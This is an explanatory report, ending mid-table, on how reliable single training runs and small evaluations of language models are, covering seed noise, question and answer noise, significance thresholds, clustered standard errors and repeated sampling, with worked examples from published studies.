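# Statistical reliability of single-run training comparisons and small language-model evaluations

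## What a training comparison measures and what makes it noisy

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue text. Before training one, developers have to make many choices, such as which documents to include, how quickly to adjust the model as it learns, and which examples of safe answers to show it at the end. Few of these choices can be settled by theory, so developers train two versions that differ in one respect, give both the same test, and keep the version that scores higher. They often train each version only once, and the test is often short, so chance alone can produce a gap between the two scores.

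Suppose a team has a working model, A, and a proposal to add more mathematics to its training text. The team trains A once, trains the altered version, B, once, and asks both the same 100 questions. A gets 52 right and B gets 54. The team now has to pick one as the basis for a much larger model.

The *training recipe* is everything the team sets for a training run: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the schedule, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. An *ablation* is an experiment that changes one part of the recipe and compares the result with that of the original. If a team changes several things at once and the score rises, it cannot tell which change was responsible, so Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to building language models, limits each ablation to one change.

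Training is partly random, mainly in the starting values of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the data. Software generates these random choices from a number called the *training seed*, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. They test a model with an *eval*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

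So the team has scores for two checkpoints, while its question concerns two recipes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the quantity it is after:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi]$$

Here ψ is the existing recipe, *a* the change, ∅ no change, *y* the outcome (for the team, the eval score) and E an average over random variation. In the ideal experiment behind this definition, one would train many models with the change and many without, then compare their average outcomes. König and colleagues count random seeds as part of the recipe. More commonly, people speak of "the same recipe with another seed", which treats the seed as separate from the recipe, and the average is then taken over seeds. The team has trained one model with the change and one without.

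### How far 100 questions can separate two scores

The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of a score or of a difference between scores: roughly, how far the number would move if someone repeated the measurement. For a share *s* of right answers on *n* independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

which comes to 5.0 percentage points for A and the same for B. If one treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(5.0² + 5.0²), or 7.1 points. A *95% confidence interval* is a range from a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. One computes it here as the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and for the team it runs from about −12 to +16 points.

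Analysts call a gap *significant* at the 5% level when two equally good models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Such models would produce a gap of 2 points or more, in either direction, about four times in five.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. If B is truly 2 points better, this test has a power of about 6%, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a comparison can detect with a given power. At the customary 80% power, it is 2.8 standard errors, or about 20 points. A paired comparison, which uses the score differences on each shared question, usually lowers that figure. But even in the team's best case, where B answers two questions correctly that A missed and misses none that A got right, both differences would favor the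 same model half the time if each were equally likely to favor A or B.

### Four sources of variation

All these figures assume that the comparison is repeated by giving the same two checkpoints another 100 questions of the same kind. They don't include the variation in scores that comes from retraining a model or rewording a prompt. Measuring the first would require repeating the training, and measuring the second would require testing the checkpoints with reworded prompts.

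| Source | What varies | What one repeats to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed noise | Initial weights, data order | The training run, with a new training seed |
| Question noise | Which questions the eval happens to contain | The drawing of questions, for the same checkpoint |
| Answer noise | The model's answer to one and the same question | The question, put to the same checkpoint again |
| Set-up noise | Prompt wording, answer format, grader, software, hardware | The eval, with one of these changed |

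*Seed noise* is the standard deviation of a score across training runs that differ only in their training seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested for it only after weeks of comparing recipes for a Greek-language model. Changing the seed alone moved the score by 7.7 points, more than any recipe change they had measured. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, so the spread came from training. If a model samples its answers instead, the spread also includes noise from sampling unless the team averages over several tries. In recipes with several training stages, each stage has its own seed. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on models of spoken language, attributes most of the training variance to the first stage, the encoder, so retraining only the later stage would have missed most of the variance.

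*Question noise* is harder to observe directly, because a second eval of the same kind and quality rarely exists. Statisticians infer it from how much the model's results vary across the questions they have. Rerunning the eval doesn't reveal it, as an example close to the team's case in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both would give the same answers on every rerun. Yet across possible sets of 100 questions, the number right has a standard deviation of 5. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for one model run three times with different random seeds for its answers. It warns readers not to use these figures to judge whether two models differ, since the questions stayed the same.

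Whether an error bar should include question noise depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the eval, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Someone studying for a driving test with a published question list needs only benchmark accuracy. The team is using its 100 questions to estimate performance on similar ones, so it needs generalized accuracy, and its error bar should include question noise.

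*Answer noise* arises because a language model normally picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable word. The literature has no agreed name for this noise. Wang's "prediction noise" includes it but can also include variation from prompt formatting and training seeds, while Miller uses "conditional variance" and NIST refers to a within-question component. Readers who see any of these terms on an error bar have to check what was repeated to calculate it.

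*Set-up noise* comes from the software, prompts and graders used with the model. Hugging Face tells developers to retest after even a seemingly harmless library upgrade, because they could otherwise spend days investigating a performance drop caused by an unrelated software update. If the team scored A before such an upgrade and B after it, the 2-point difference could come entirely from the upgrade. A set-up that shifts both scores equally distorts each score but not the difference between them. The comparison becomes misleading when a prompt or grader happens to suit one recipe better.

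### The law of total variance

For a single checkpoint with a fixed set-up, question noise and answer noise add up exactly. Let *s* be the score on one answer to a randomly drawn question *x*. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(s\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the variance of expected scores across questions, and the second is the average variance of answers within a question. Take four invented questions on which a model has different chances *p* of answering correctly:

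| Question | Chance of a right answer, *p* | Squared distance from the mean, (*p* − 0.6)² | Variance of the answer, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The question part of the variance is 0.10 and the answer part is 0.14. Their total, 0.24, equals 0.6 × 0.4, the variance of any right-or-wrong score with a mean of 0.6. On an eval of 100 independent questions with this mix of difficulty, the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 points. The question part alone would give 3.2 points and the answer part alone 3.7, which don't sum to 4.9 because variances add but standard errors don't. If the team asks each question ten times and averages the scores, the answer part falls to 0.014, the question part stays at 0.10, and the standard error falls to 3.4 points.

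When answers are scored right or wrong, the average score determines the total variance, so the variance of two evals with the same average can differ only in how it divides between repeated tries at the same question and differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work by Keller and colleagues, includes a real example. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across tries at the same question, but their scores varied more from one question to the next. More tries per question would therefore reduce noise more on the logic task.

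Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the noise. If the four questions were true-or-false, the model would then always get the first two right and the last two wrong. The answer part of the variance drops to zero, but the question part rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the score falls from 60 to 50. Miller works through similar cases and advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance.

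None of this reaches the training seed. Wang points out that the seeds for answers act on each question separately, whereas a training seed does not. It can raise or lower a model's results on many questions together, and the spread of scores within one checkpoint gives no sign of that. For the score of a recipe after one training run, the law therefore needs another term:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = V_{\text{seed}} + \frac{V_{\text{question}} + V_{\text{answer}}}{n}$$

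where *V*<sub>seed</sub> is the variance, across training seeds, of the score that a checkpoint would get on an unlimited supply of questions. A longer eval shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. Suppose the seed moves that score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two runs of one identical recipe would then differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, however long the eval, and the team's gap would be an ordinary result of changing nothing.

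### Why developers train once and test on little

Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Each used the full-size model but trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of the final 11 trillion. Together, the ablations still took 115,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Running every ablation three times would have taken 345,600 GPU-hours, more than the main run.

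König and colleagues describe training runs on tens of thousands of GPUs, so large that developers can do them only once. Developers also spend heavily on work around those runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Testing an old idea again with a second seed uses compute from that budget that could go to testing a new idea, and Hugging Face wants ablations to be fast so that a team can test more hypotheses.

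Evals stay small for related reasons. Hugging Face scored most of its ablations on 1,000 questions per eval, accepting more noise to save time. On MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, using 1,000 raises the standard error of a score near 50% from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Other evals are short because a specialist must write and check each question, or because a model needs many steps with software tools to complete each task. Wang notes that these agentic evals often have fewer than 1,000 tasks. They are also expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts, and that a single run of GAIA, a test of AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. Five runs to estimate answer noise would cost about $14,000 and would not measure question noise or seed noise.

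The team can use the result internally to decide which recipe to carry forward. It has to pick one, and if B costs no more than A, a wrong pick means at worst a somewhat weaker model, so choosing B on a 2-point lead is defensible. The company may also publish the result as evidence that extra mathematics improves the model or, had the ablation concerned safety training, that the new training reduces harmful answers. Readers of such a claim did not run the experiment, usually cannot repeat it, and may rely on it for decisions the team never had in mind, so claiming that B is better than A requires stronger evidence than scores of 54 and 52.

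## Measuring how far identical training runs differ

The team can find out what a 2-point gap is worth by training A again with a new seed and nothing else changed. Suppose it does this four times, and the five versions of A get 52, 50, 53, 49 and 51 of the same 100 questions right. For *k* runs with scores *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>k</sub> and mean *ȳ*, the estimate of seed noise is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

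which comes to 1.6 points here, around a mean of 51.

One run of A and one run of B each carry this noise, so if the recipes are equally good, the gap between the two runs has a standard deviation of *s*√2. A handful of runs gives only a rough value of *s*. To allow for that, the cut-off comes from Student's *t* distribution, which is wider than the normal curve when the runs are few. The team should treat two single runs as different only if

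$$|y_B-y_A| > t_{0.975,\,k-1}\cdot s\sqrt{2}$$

where *t*<sub>0.975, k−1</sub> is the value that the distribution exceeds 2.5% of the time. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, derives this rule for five runs, where *t* is 2.776 and the threshold is 3.93*s*. For the team that is 6.2 points, about three times B's lead.

| Baseline runs, *k* | Threshold for two single runs | Threshold for one new run against the baseline mean | 95% confidence interval for the true seed noise |
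|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0*s* | 15.6*s* | 0.45*s* to 32*s* |
| 3 | 6.09*s* | 4.97*s* | 0.52*s* to 6.3*s* |
| 5 | 3.93*s* | 3.04*s* | 0.60*s* to 2.9*s* |
| 10 | 3.20*s* | 2.37*s* | 0.69*s* to 1.8*s* |
| 20 | 2.96*s* | 2.14*s* | 0.76*s* to 1.5*s* |
| Noise known exactly | 2.77*s* | 1.96*s* | – |

Most of the benefit comes within the first five runs. The third column applies when the team compares B with the average of its five A runs, which makes better use of them than comparing B with just one. The standard error is then *s*√(1 + 1/*k*), and the threshold falls to 4.8 points. B's score of 54 is 3 points above the A mean of 51, so the difference is still below the threshold.

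If the team trains both recipes *S* times and pools their standard deviations, the threshold for the gap between the two means is *t*<sub>0.975, 2S−2</sub> · *s*√(2/*S*). That gives 2.27*s* with three seeds each and 1.46*s* with five. (Chanin prints roughly 1.6*s* and 1.0*s* for these cases, but the formula in the same passage yields the larger values.)

The rule assumes that B is as noisy as A and that the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A team can't check either assumption with a single run of B, and a change such as a higher learning rate can make training less stable. The value of *s* also applies only to the eval used to measure it. Retrained models get different individual questions right, and these differences average out less over 100 questions than over 10,000. A team that changes the length of its eval therefore has to score its baseline runs again, but it doesn't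 have to retrain them.

Repeating only the baseline takes much less compute than repeating every ablation. Hugging Face's ablations for SmolLM3 averaged at most about 1,150 GPU-hours each. Four extra runs of the baseline would have added about 4,600 GPU-hours, or 4% of the compute used for the ablations.

The threshold limits false alarms, but a real improvement can fail to reach it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book, gives the usual formula for the number of seeds per recipe that yields 80% power:

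$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here σ is the seed noise and Δ is the true difference. Verma's own runs used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and had a seed noise of about 5 points. At that level, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. If the seed noise were half a point, about four seeds per recipe would be enough to detect a 1-point gain.

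### Seed noise in ten 7B models

The size of σ depends on the kind of training. Pretraining is the long stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each and scored them on 13 benchmarks. The runs differed only in the seed for the initial weights.

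The table gives the standard deviation across the ten finished models for four of these benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. HumanEval consists of small programming problems, and in COPA the model picks which of two statements is the cause or effect of a third. The last column is the standard deviation multiplied by 3.20, the factor for ten runs.

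| Eval | Questions | Mean score (%) | Seed noise (points) | Threshold for two single runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 5.6 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 6.5 |

The seed could therefore explain a 5-point difference on HumanEval, but would be unlikely to explain a half-point difference on HellaSwag. The models solved about 20 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and another model trained once would have to solve nine or ten more before the seed became an unlikely explanation for its lead.

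MMLU questions have four options, so the mean score of 25.9% in the MMLU row is barely above guessing, and the seed noise of 0.49 mostly reflects how much guesses vary. That figure may not hold for a model that can do the test. When Madaan and colleagues had the models complete the answer text instead of choosing a letter, the mean rose to 37.5% and the seed noise fell to 0.12.

All four figures probably understate seed noise as this report defines it, because the ten models received their data in the same order. The training runs were also short by current standards. SmolLM3 has less than half as many weights but was trained on about fifty times as many tokens. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores rose during training, so they suggest that the estimates may hold for longer runs, though their own runs stopped at 210 billion tokens.

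### Comparing seed noise with question noise

Madaan and colleagues also compare seed noise with the 95% confidence interval of a single model's score, and find that seed noise is generally well below it. The two numbers are on different scales, because seed noise is one standard deviation and their interval figure is the half-width, which is 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 gives a question noise that is directly comparable with seed noise. Both columns below are averages over 21 checkpoints saved during training, so the seed noise differs somewhat from the final values above.

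| Eval | Questions | Seed noise | Published 95% half-width | Question noise (half-width ÷ 1.96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 2.03 |
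| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 |

In the published figures, seed noise is smaller than question noise in every row. After the conversion, seed noise is larger on the first five evals, by more than 50% on BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU and MATH but only slightly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. All five have thousands of questions, and the variance formula for a single training run implies that seed noise should dominate on evals of that size. HellaSwag is also large, but its seed noise does not exceed its question noise. On the short evals, question noise is still about twice as large as seed noise.

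A developer who reports only the usual error bar for a large eval, calculated from one checkpoint, can therefore leave out the larger source of variation, which is the difference between training runs. Whether this matters depends on whether the decision is about a training recipe or a particular checkpoint.

### Estimates that avoid full retraining

A developer who cannot train five baseline runs can still get some idea of seed noise from one, because scores move up and down between successive checkpoints, even late in training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this movement could stand in for seed noise. They trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and evaluated the intermediate checkpoints. For each eval, they divided the standard deviation of the scores from a run's last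 few checkpoints by the mean of those scores. The result correlated strongly with the noise from initial weights (*R*² = 0.82) and from data order (*R*² = 0.86). This method requires no extra training, only the evaluation of checkpoints that developers usually save. For large models, they used the last 30 checkpoints.

The correlation makes the shortcut good for ranking evals by how noisy they are, but the checkpoint spread still can't substitute for *s*. If seed noise were exactly three times the checkpoint spread on every eval, *R*² would be 1, yet a threshold based on the checkpoint spread would be three times too low. Verma also warns that variation between checkpoints of one run cannot support a claim about how many seeds a comparison needs. A team could retrain a small model a few times to measure the ratio of seed noise to checkpoint spread, then multiply the larger model's checkpoint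 spread by that ratio, if it is willing to assume that the ratio is the same for both models.

Checkpoints of one run also share that run's history. If one seed in three leads to a much worse model, the late checkpoints of any single run will be either all good or all bad, so comparing them won't reveal the difference between seeds. The evidence for the shortcut also comes from pretraining, while the worst cases of seed noise reported in 2026 come from later stages.

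Repeating only the end of training takes less compute than repeating whole runs. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the effect of placing each document's web address before its text, and trained each version once. To justify using single runs, they returned to the 90% point in the training of their baseline, a model with 1.6 billion weights, and completed the remainder three times with different data. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks, a standard deviation of 0.1. Their method had raised the baseline's average by 1.0 point.

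With three runs the multiplier is 6.09, so the threshold would be about 0.6 and the gain would exceed it. But the three endings share their initial weights and the first 90% of their data, so 0.1 is closer to a lower bound on seed noise than to an estimate of it. The method can miss much larger variation. On OpenBookQA, one of the ten tasks, the three endings had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but earlier in the same baseline run the score had fallen from 50.2 to 44.2 and risen again to 46.6. The standard deviation at the end may be small partly because the learning rate had by then dropped close to its minimum.

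Extra endings do use much less compute, though. A full run took 1,536 GPU-hours, so two extra endings use around 300, compared with about 3,100 for two full repeats. The rest of Gao and colleagues' paper provides better evidence. The method came out ahead at four model sizes and, at one of those sizes, on two further training datasets, which makes six separately trained pairs. If the method had no effect, all six would favor the same side about 3% of the time. Single runs in varied settings can partly substitute for repeated seeds, provided the claim is that the method helps in general and not that it helps by exactly 1.0 point.

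### Training runs that collapse

Some of the 2026 studies found seed noise that was far above the levels in Madaan's table and did not look like a bell curve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-language runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic problems fell by about 20 points.

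The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% interval for the true value is 2.3 to 27.7. Two single runs of this recipe would have to differ by 27 points to satisfy the rule above. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

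They also estimate that training noise is roughly twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test, which they give as ±3.4 points without saying whether that is a standard error or a 95% half-width. It is probably a half-width, because the standard error for 1,000 right-or-wrong questions cannot exceed 1.6 points. If so, the ratio of the standard deviation between runs to the standard error of the test is about 2.5. Their factor of two fits the 7.7-point range between their runs better than it fits the standard deviation. Training noise was larger than sampling error on either reading, but three runs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

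Sahu and Pandey (2026) withdrew a claim made in an earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. They were training a web agent to stop making specific mistakes, such as failing to click a certain search filter. The draft had reported no successes in 14 tries and concluded that training could not fix this mistake. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the agent made the right click on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test screens.

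The standard deviation of those five numbers is 0.39, which puts the threshold for two single runs at 1.5. Success rates only range from 0 to 1, so no gap between two single runs could exceed that threshold. Sahu and Pandey then increased the number of runs to ten and found two clusters, around 0.09 and 0.80. A test for two peaks gave *p* = 0.07, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level. If the clusters are real, few runs fall near the mean, so reporting every run is more useful than reporting a mean and standard deviation.

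They also estimated how often noise of this size would reverse a result. A true improvement of 7.7 points, which another group had reported for a similar agent, would look like a decline in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons. Nobody has measured the seed noise in that group's experiment, so this estimate does not show that the published gain is wrong.

### What a repeat has to vary

To find the source of the variation, Sahu and Pandey then collected three fresh batches of training data for each of three tasks and trained with eight seeds on each batch. Retesting the same checkpoint gave the same result. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance. On the hardest task, the batch of data explained 48%, and they attribute most of the remainder to run-to-run nondeterminism, meaning differences that persist when the settings are the same. One configuration scored 0.05 after one training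 run and 0.86 after the next, with identical settings.

Changing only the seed does not always show how much a result would vary if someone repeated the work. When developers generate the training data themselves, for instance by recording an agent's attempts, a fair repeat includes generating it again. Sahu and Pandey found that using different subsamples of one batch, instead of collecting new data for each run, halved the apparent noise from 0.36 to 0.18. It also hid the collapses. None of the 24 subsampled runs fell below 0.10, compared with 3 of the 10 runs with newly collected data.

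Some evals add randomness of their own. Chanin examined a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. These tests involve random choices, such as which parts to examine. Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged autoencoder, so the thresholds contain no training noise. The steadiest measures had scores around 0.8 and thresholds below 0.01. Another measure had an average score of 0.094 and a threshold of 0.083.

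Chanin separately trained four variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. On nine measures, each seed produced a different winner. Four equally good variants would do this by chance 38% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 measures, so Chanin treats the count only as an illustration. On nine other measures, the same variant won with all three seeds, which would happen on only about two measures by chance. The four measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the model's activity put the variants in the same order with every seed. The 12 training runs were therefore enough to rank the variants on some measures but not on others.

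### Results that survive a change of seed

Several findings from 2026 did hold up. For example, in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs, with rewards that ranged from lenient to strict about speed. Lenient rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, and strict rewards led to more wrong answers. This trade-off persisted across random seeds in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

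They trained models at six levels of strictness, and late in training the share of problems solved was nearly the same at all six. Seed noise would have added to the spread among those models, so even without the repeats there is reason to think it was small on that measure. Repeating such experiments takes a lot of computing time. Zheng and colleagues report that one of their larger runs took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or some 11,000 GPU-hours.

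Some results can be stable across runs even when others from the same runs are not. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all three of their Greek models reasoned in Greek practically all the time, including the one whose accuracy collapsed. One accuracy difference of 6.9 points, which they estimated from 15 separately trained models, also held up. In Sahu and Pandey's study, teaching the agent to stop once a task was finished worked with every seed, at an average rate of 0.97. They suggest that a correction is easier to teach reliably when it is one fixed action than when it requires an exact position on the screen.

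These studies don't support a single figure for seed noise in language models. It ranged from about a tenth of a point on HellaSwag to nearly 40 points for the agent's search filter, so a team that uses a value measured in a different kind of training could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### When one seed is defensible

One run per recipe can be enough if the difference is far larger than plausible seed noise. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's test, none of 1,000 reasoning traces were in Greek before training, and more than 97% were afterwards. One run can also be enough for a smaller difference if someone has measured seed noise for the same eval on a similar model and kind of training. For example, a 1-point gain on HellaSwag in a 7B pretraining run is well above the 0.4-point threshold from Madaan and colleagues, and would still be large enough if varying the data order doubled the noise.

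Reseeding is also unnecessary when the claim concerns one finished model, as when a company reports how often its released model gives harmful answers. If the company credits the low rate to its new safety training, it is making a claim about the training method, so variation between seeds matters.

Verma defends a one-seed measurement of EAGLE-3, a method for speeding up text generation, on the grounds that the result varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 points between temperature settings. This is reasonable for measuring the performance of a finished system, but not for measuring a gain from training, because agreement between prompts does not indicate what another seed would produce. Verma also rules out single seeds for small accuracy gains and for claims that a method is stable, and withdrew an earlier one-seed finding that storing a model's weights at lower precision did not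 reduce quality, after checking how many seeds that finding required.

Negative results deserve particular suspicion. To claim that training cannot fix a problem is to make a claim about every possible run, and Sahu and Pandey's 0 out of 14 turned out to be an unlucky result from a method that often worked. The same caution applies to a single run in which safety training appears to do no damage elsewhere.

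If a team has time for only one extra run, it should repeat the baseline, preferably before running the ablations. Two baseline runs are too few to establish an improvement in practice, because the threshold is 12.7 times the gap between them, but they can easily cast doubt on one. If two runs of A differ by 3 points, the team has no reason to credit B's 2-point lead to the added mathematics.

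## Putting an error bar on one score from a small test

An error bar on one finished model's score has to cover question noise and answer noise, but not seed noise. Suppose the model gets 15 of 30 mathematics questions right. The formula for right-or-wrong scores gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 50% ± 18 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be a third or two thirds. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing the interval to ±9 points would take 120 questions, and ±5 points about 385.

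Some evals give partial credit. For those, and for any other kind of score, Miller estimates the variance from the question scores *s*<sub>i</sub> themselves:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

If the model had earned 0.3 on half of the 30 questions and 0.7 on the other half, its average would again be 50%, but the standard error would be only 3.7 points. The right-or-wrong formula would still give 9.1 points. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this formula for scores with partial credit, which made some of its intervals too wide.

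Charts often show one standard error on each side of the score. In the example, that bar would run from 41% to 59%, while the 95% interval runs from 32% to 68%. A bar of one standard error covers the true value in only about 68% of repetitions, but Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, warns that readers treat it as nearly certain to contain that value. Arawjo found that Google DeepMind reported standard errors, the data company Scale AI printed a plus-or-minus figure without saying what it was, and the evaluation group METR plotted labeled 95% intervals. Doubling a standard-error bar gives roughly the 95% interval, but readers can't tell whether to double a bar that has no label.

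### Questions that share a source

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests usually ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. For clustered questions, Miller's formula works with *D*<sub>c</sub>, the sum of the deviations from the mean score within cluster *c*:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}}{n},\qquad D_c=\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)$$

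Deviations are summed within each cluster before squaring, so similar results within a cluster increase the standard error. Suppose the 30 questions come from ten passages with three questions each, and the model gets all three right on five passages and all three wrong on the other five. The deviations for each passage then sum to +1.5 or −1.5, the squares of these sums total 22.5, and the standard error is √22.5/30, or 15.8 points. Ten independent questions would give the same standard error, because the second and third questions on each passage added no information. If the model instead got three right on two passages, two right on three, one right on three and none right on two, the standard error would be 10.8 points.

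Miller used Anthropic's models to measure the effect on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

| Eval | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
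|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H therefore measures a model more precisely than DROP does, with about a third as many questions.

To plan an eval, one can use the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With *m* questions per cluster it is

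$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same cluster. The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. It can be much higher when questions are near-copies of each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template, and found a ρ of 0.74. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide as before and covered the true score only 51% of the time.

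Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few clusters, because a few clusters give a poor estimate of how much clusters vary. Qiu tested a closely related method, which resamples whole templates, and its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. With 40 tasks, coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two projects and zero when they came from one, since a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

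Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' published results on the same eval, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For ten GSM-Symbolic templates, this raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Across the concentrated designs on both evals, the widened intervals covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The correction failed for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 tries succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

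### Answering each question several times

More questions reduce both question noise and answer noise. If a team can't get more questions, it can have the model answer each one *K* times and use the average as that question's score, which divides the answer part of the variance by *K*. Miller considers a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The question part of the variance is then 1/12 and the answer part is 1/6, so the total variance with *K* answers per question is (1 + 2/*K*)/3 times the variance with one answer. In this case, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it.

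For a 30-question eval, this works out as follows. The last column shows the standard error if the team collected the same number of answers on new questions instead.

| Answers per question, *K* | Variance remaining | SE with 30 questions (points) | SE with 30 × *K* different questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 67% | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
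| 32 | 35% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 5.3 | – |

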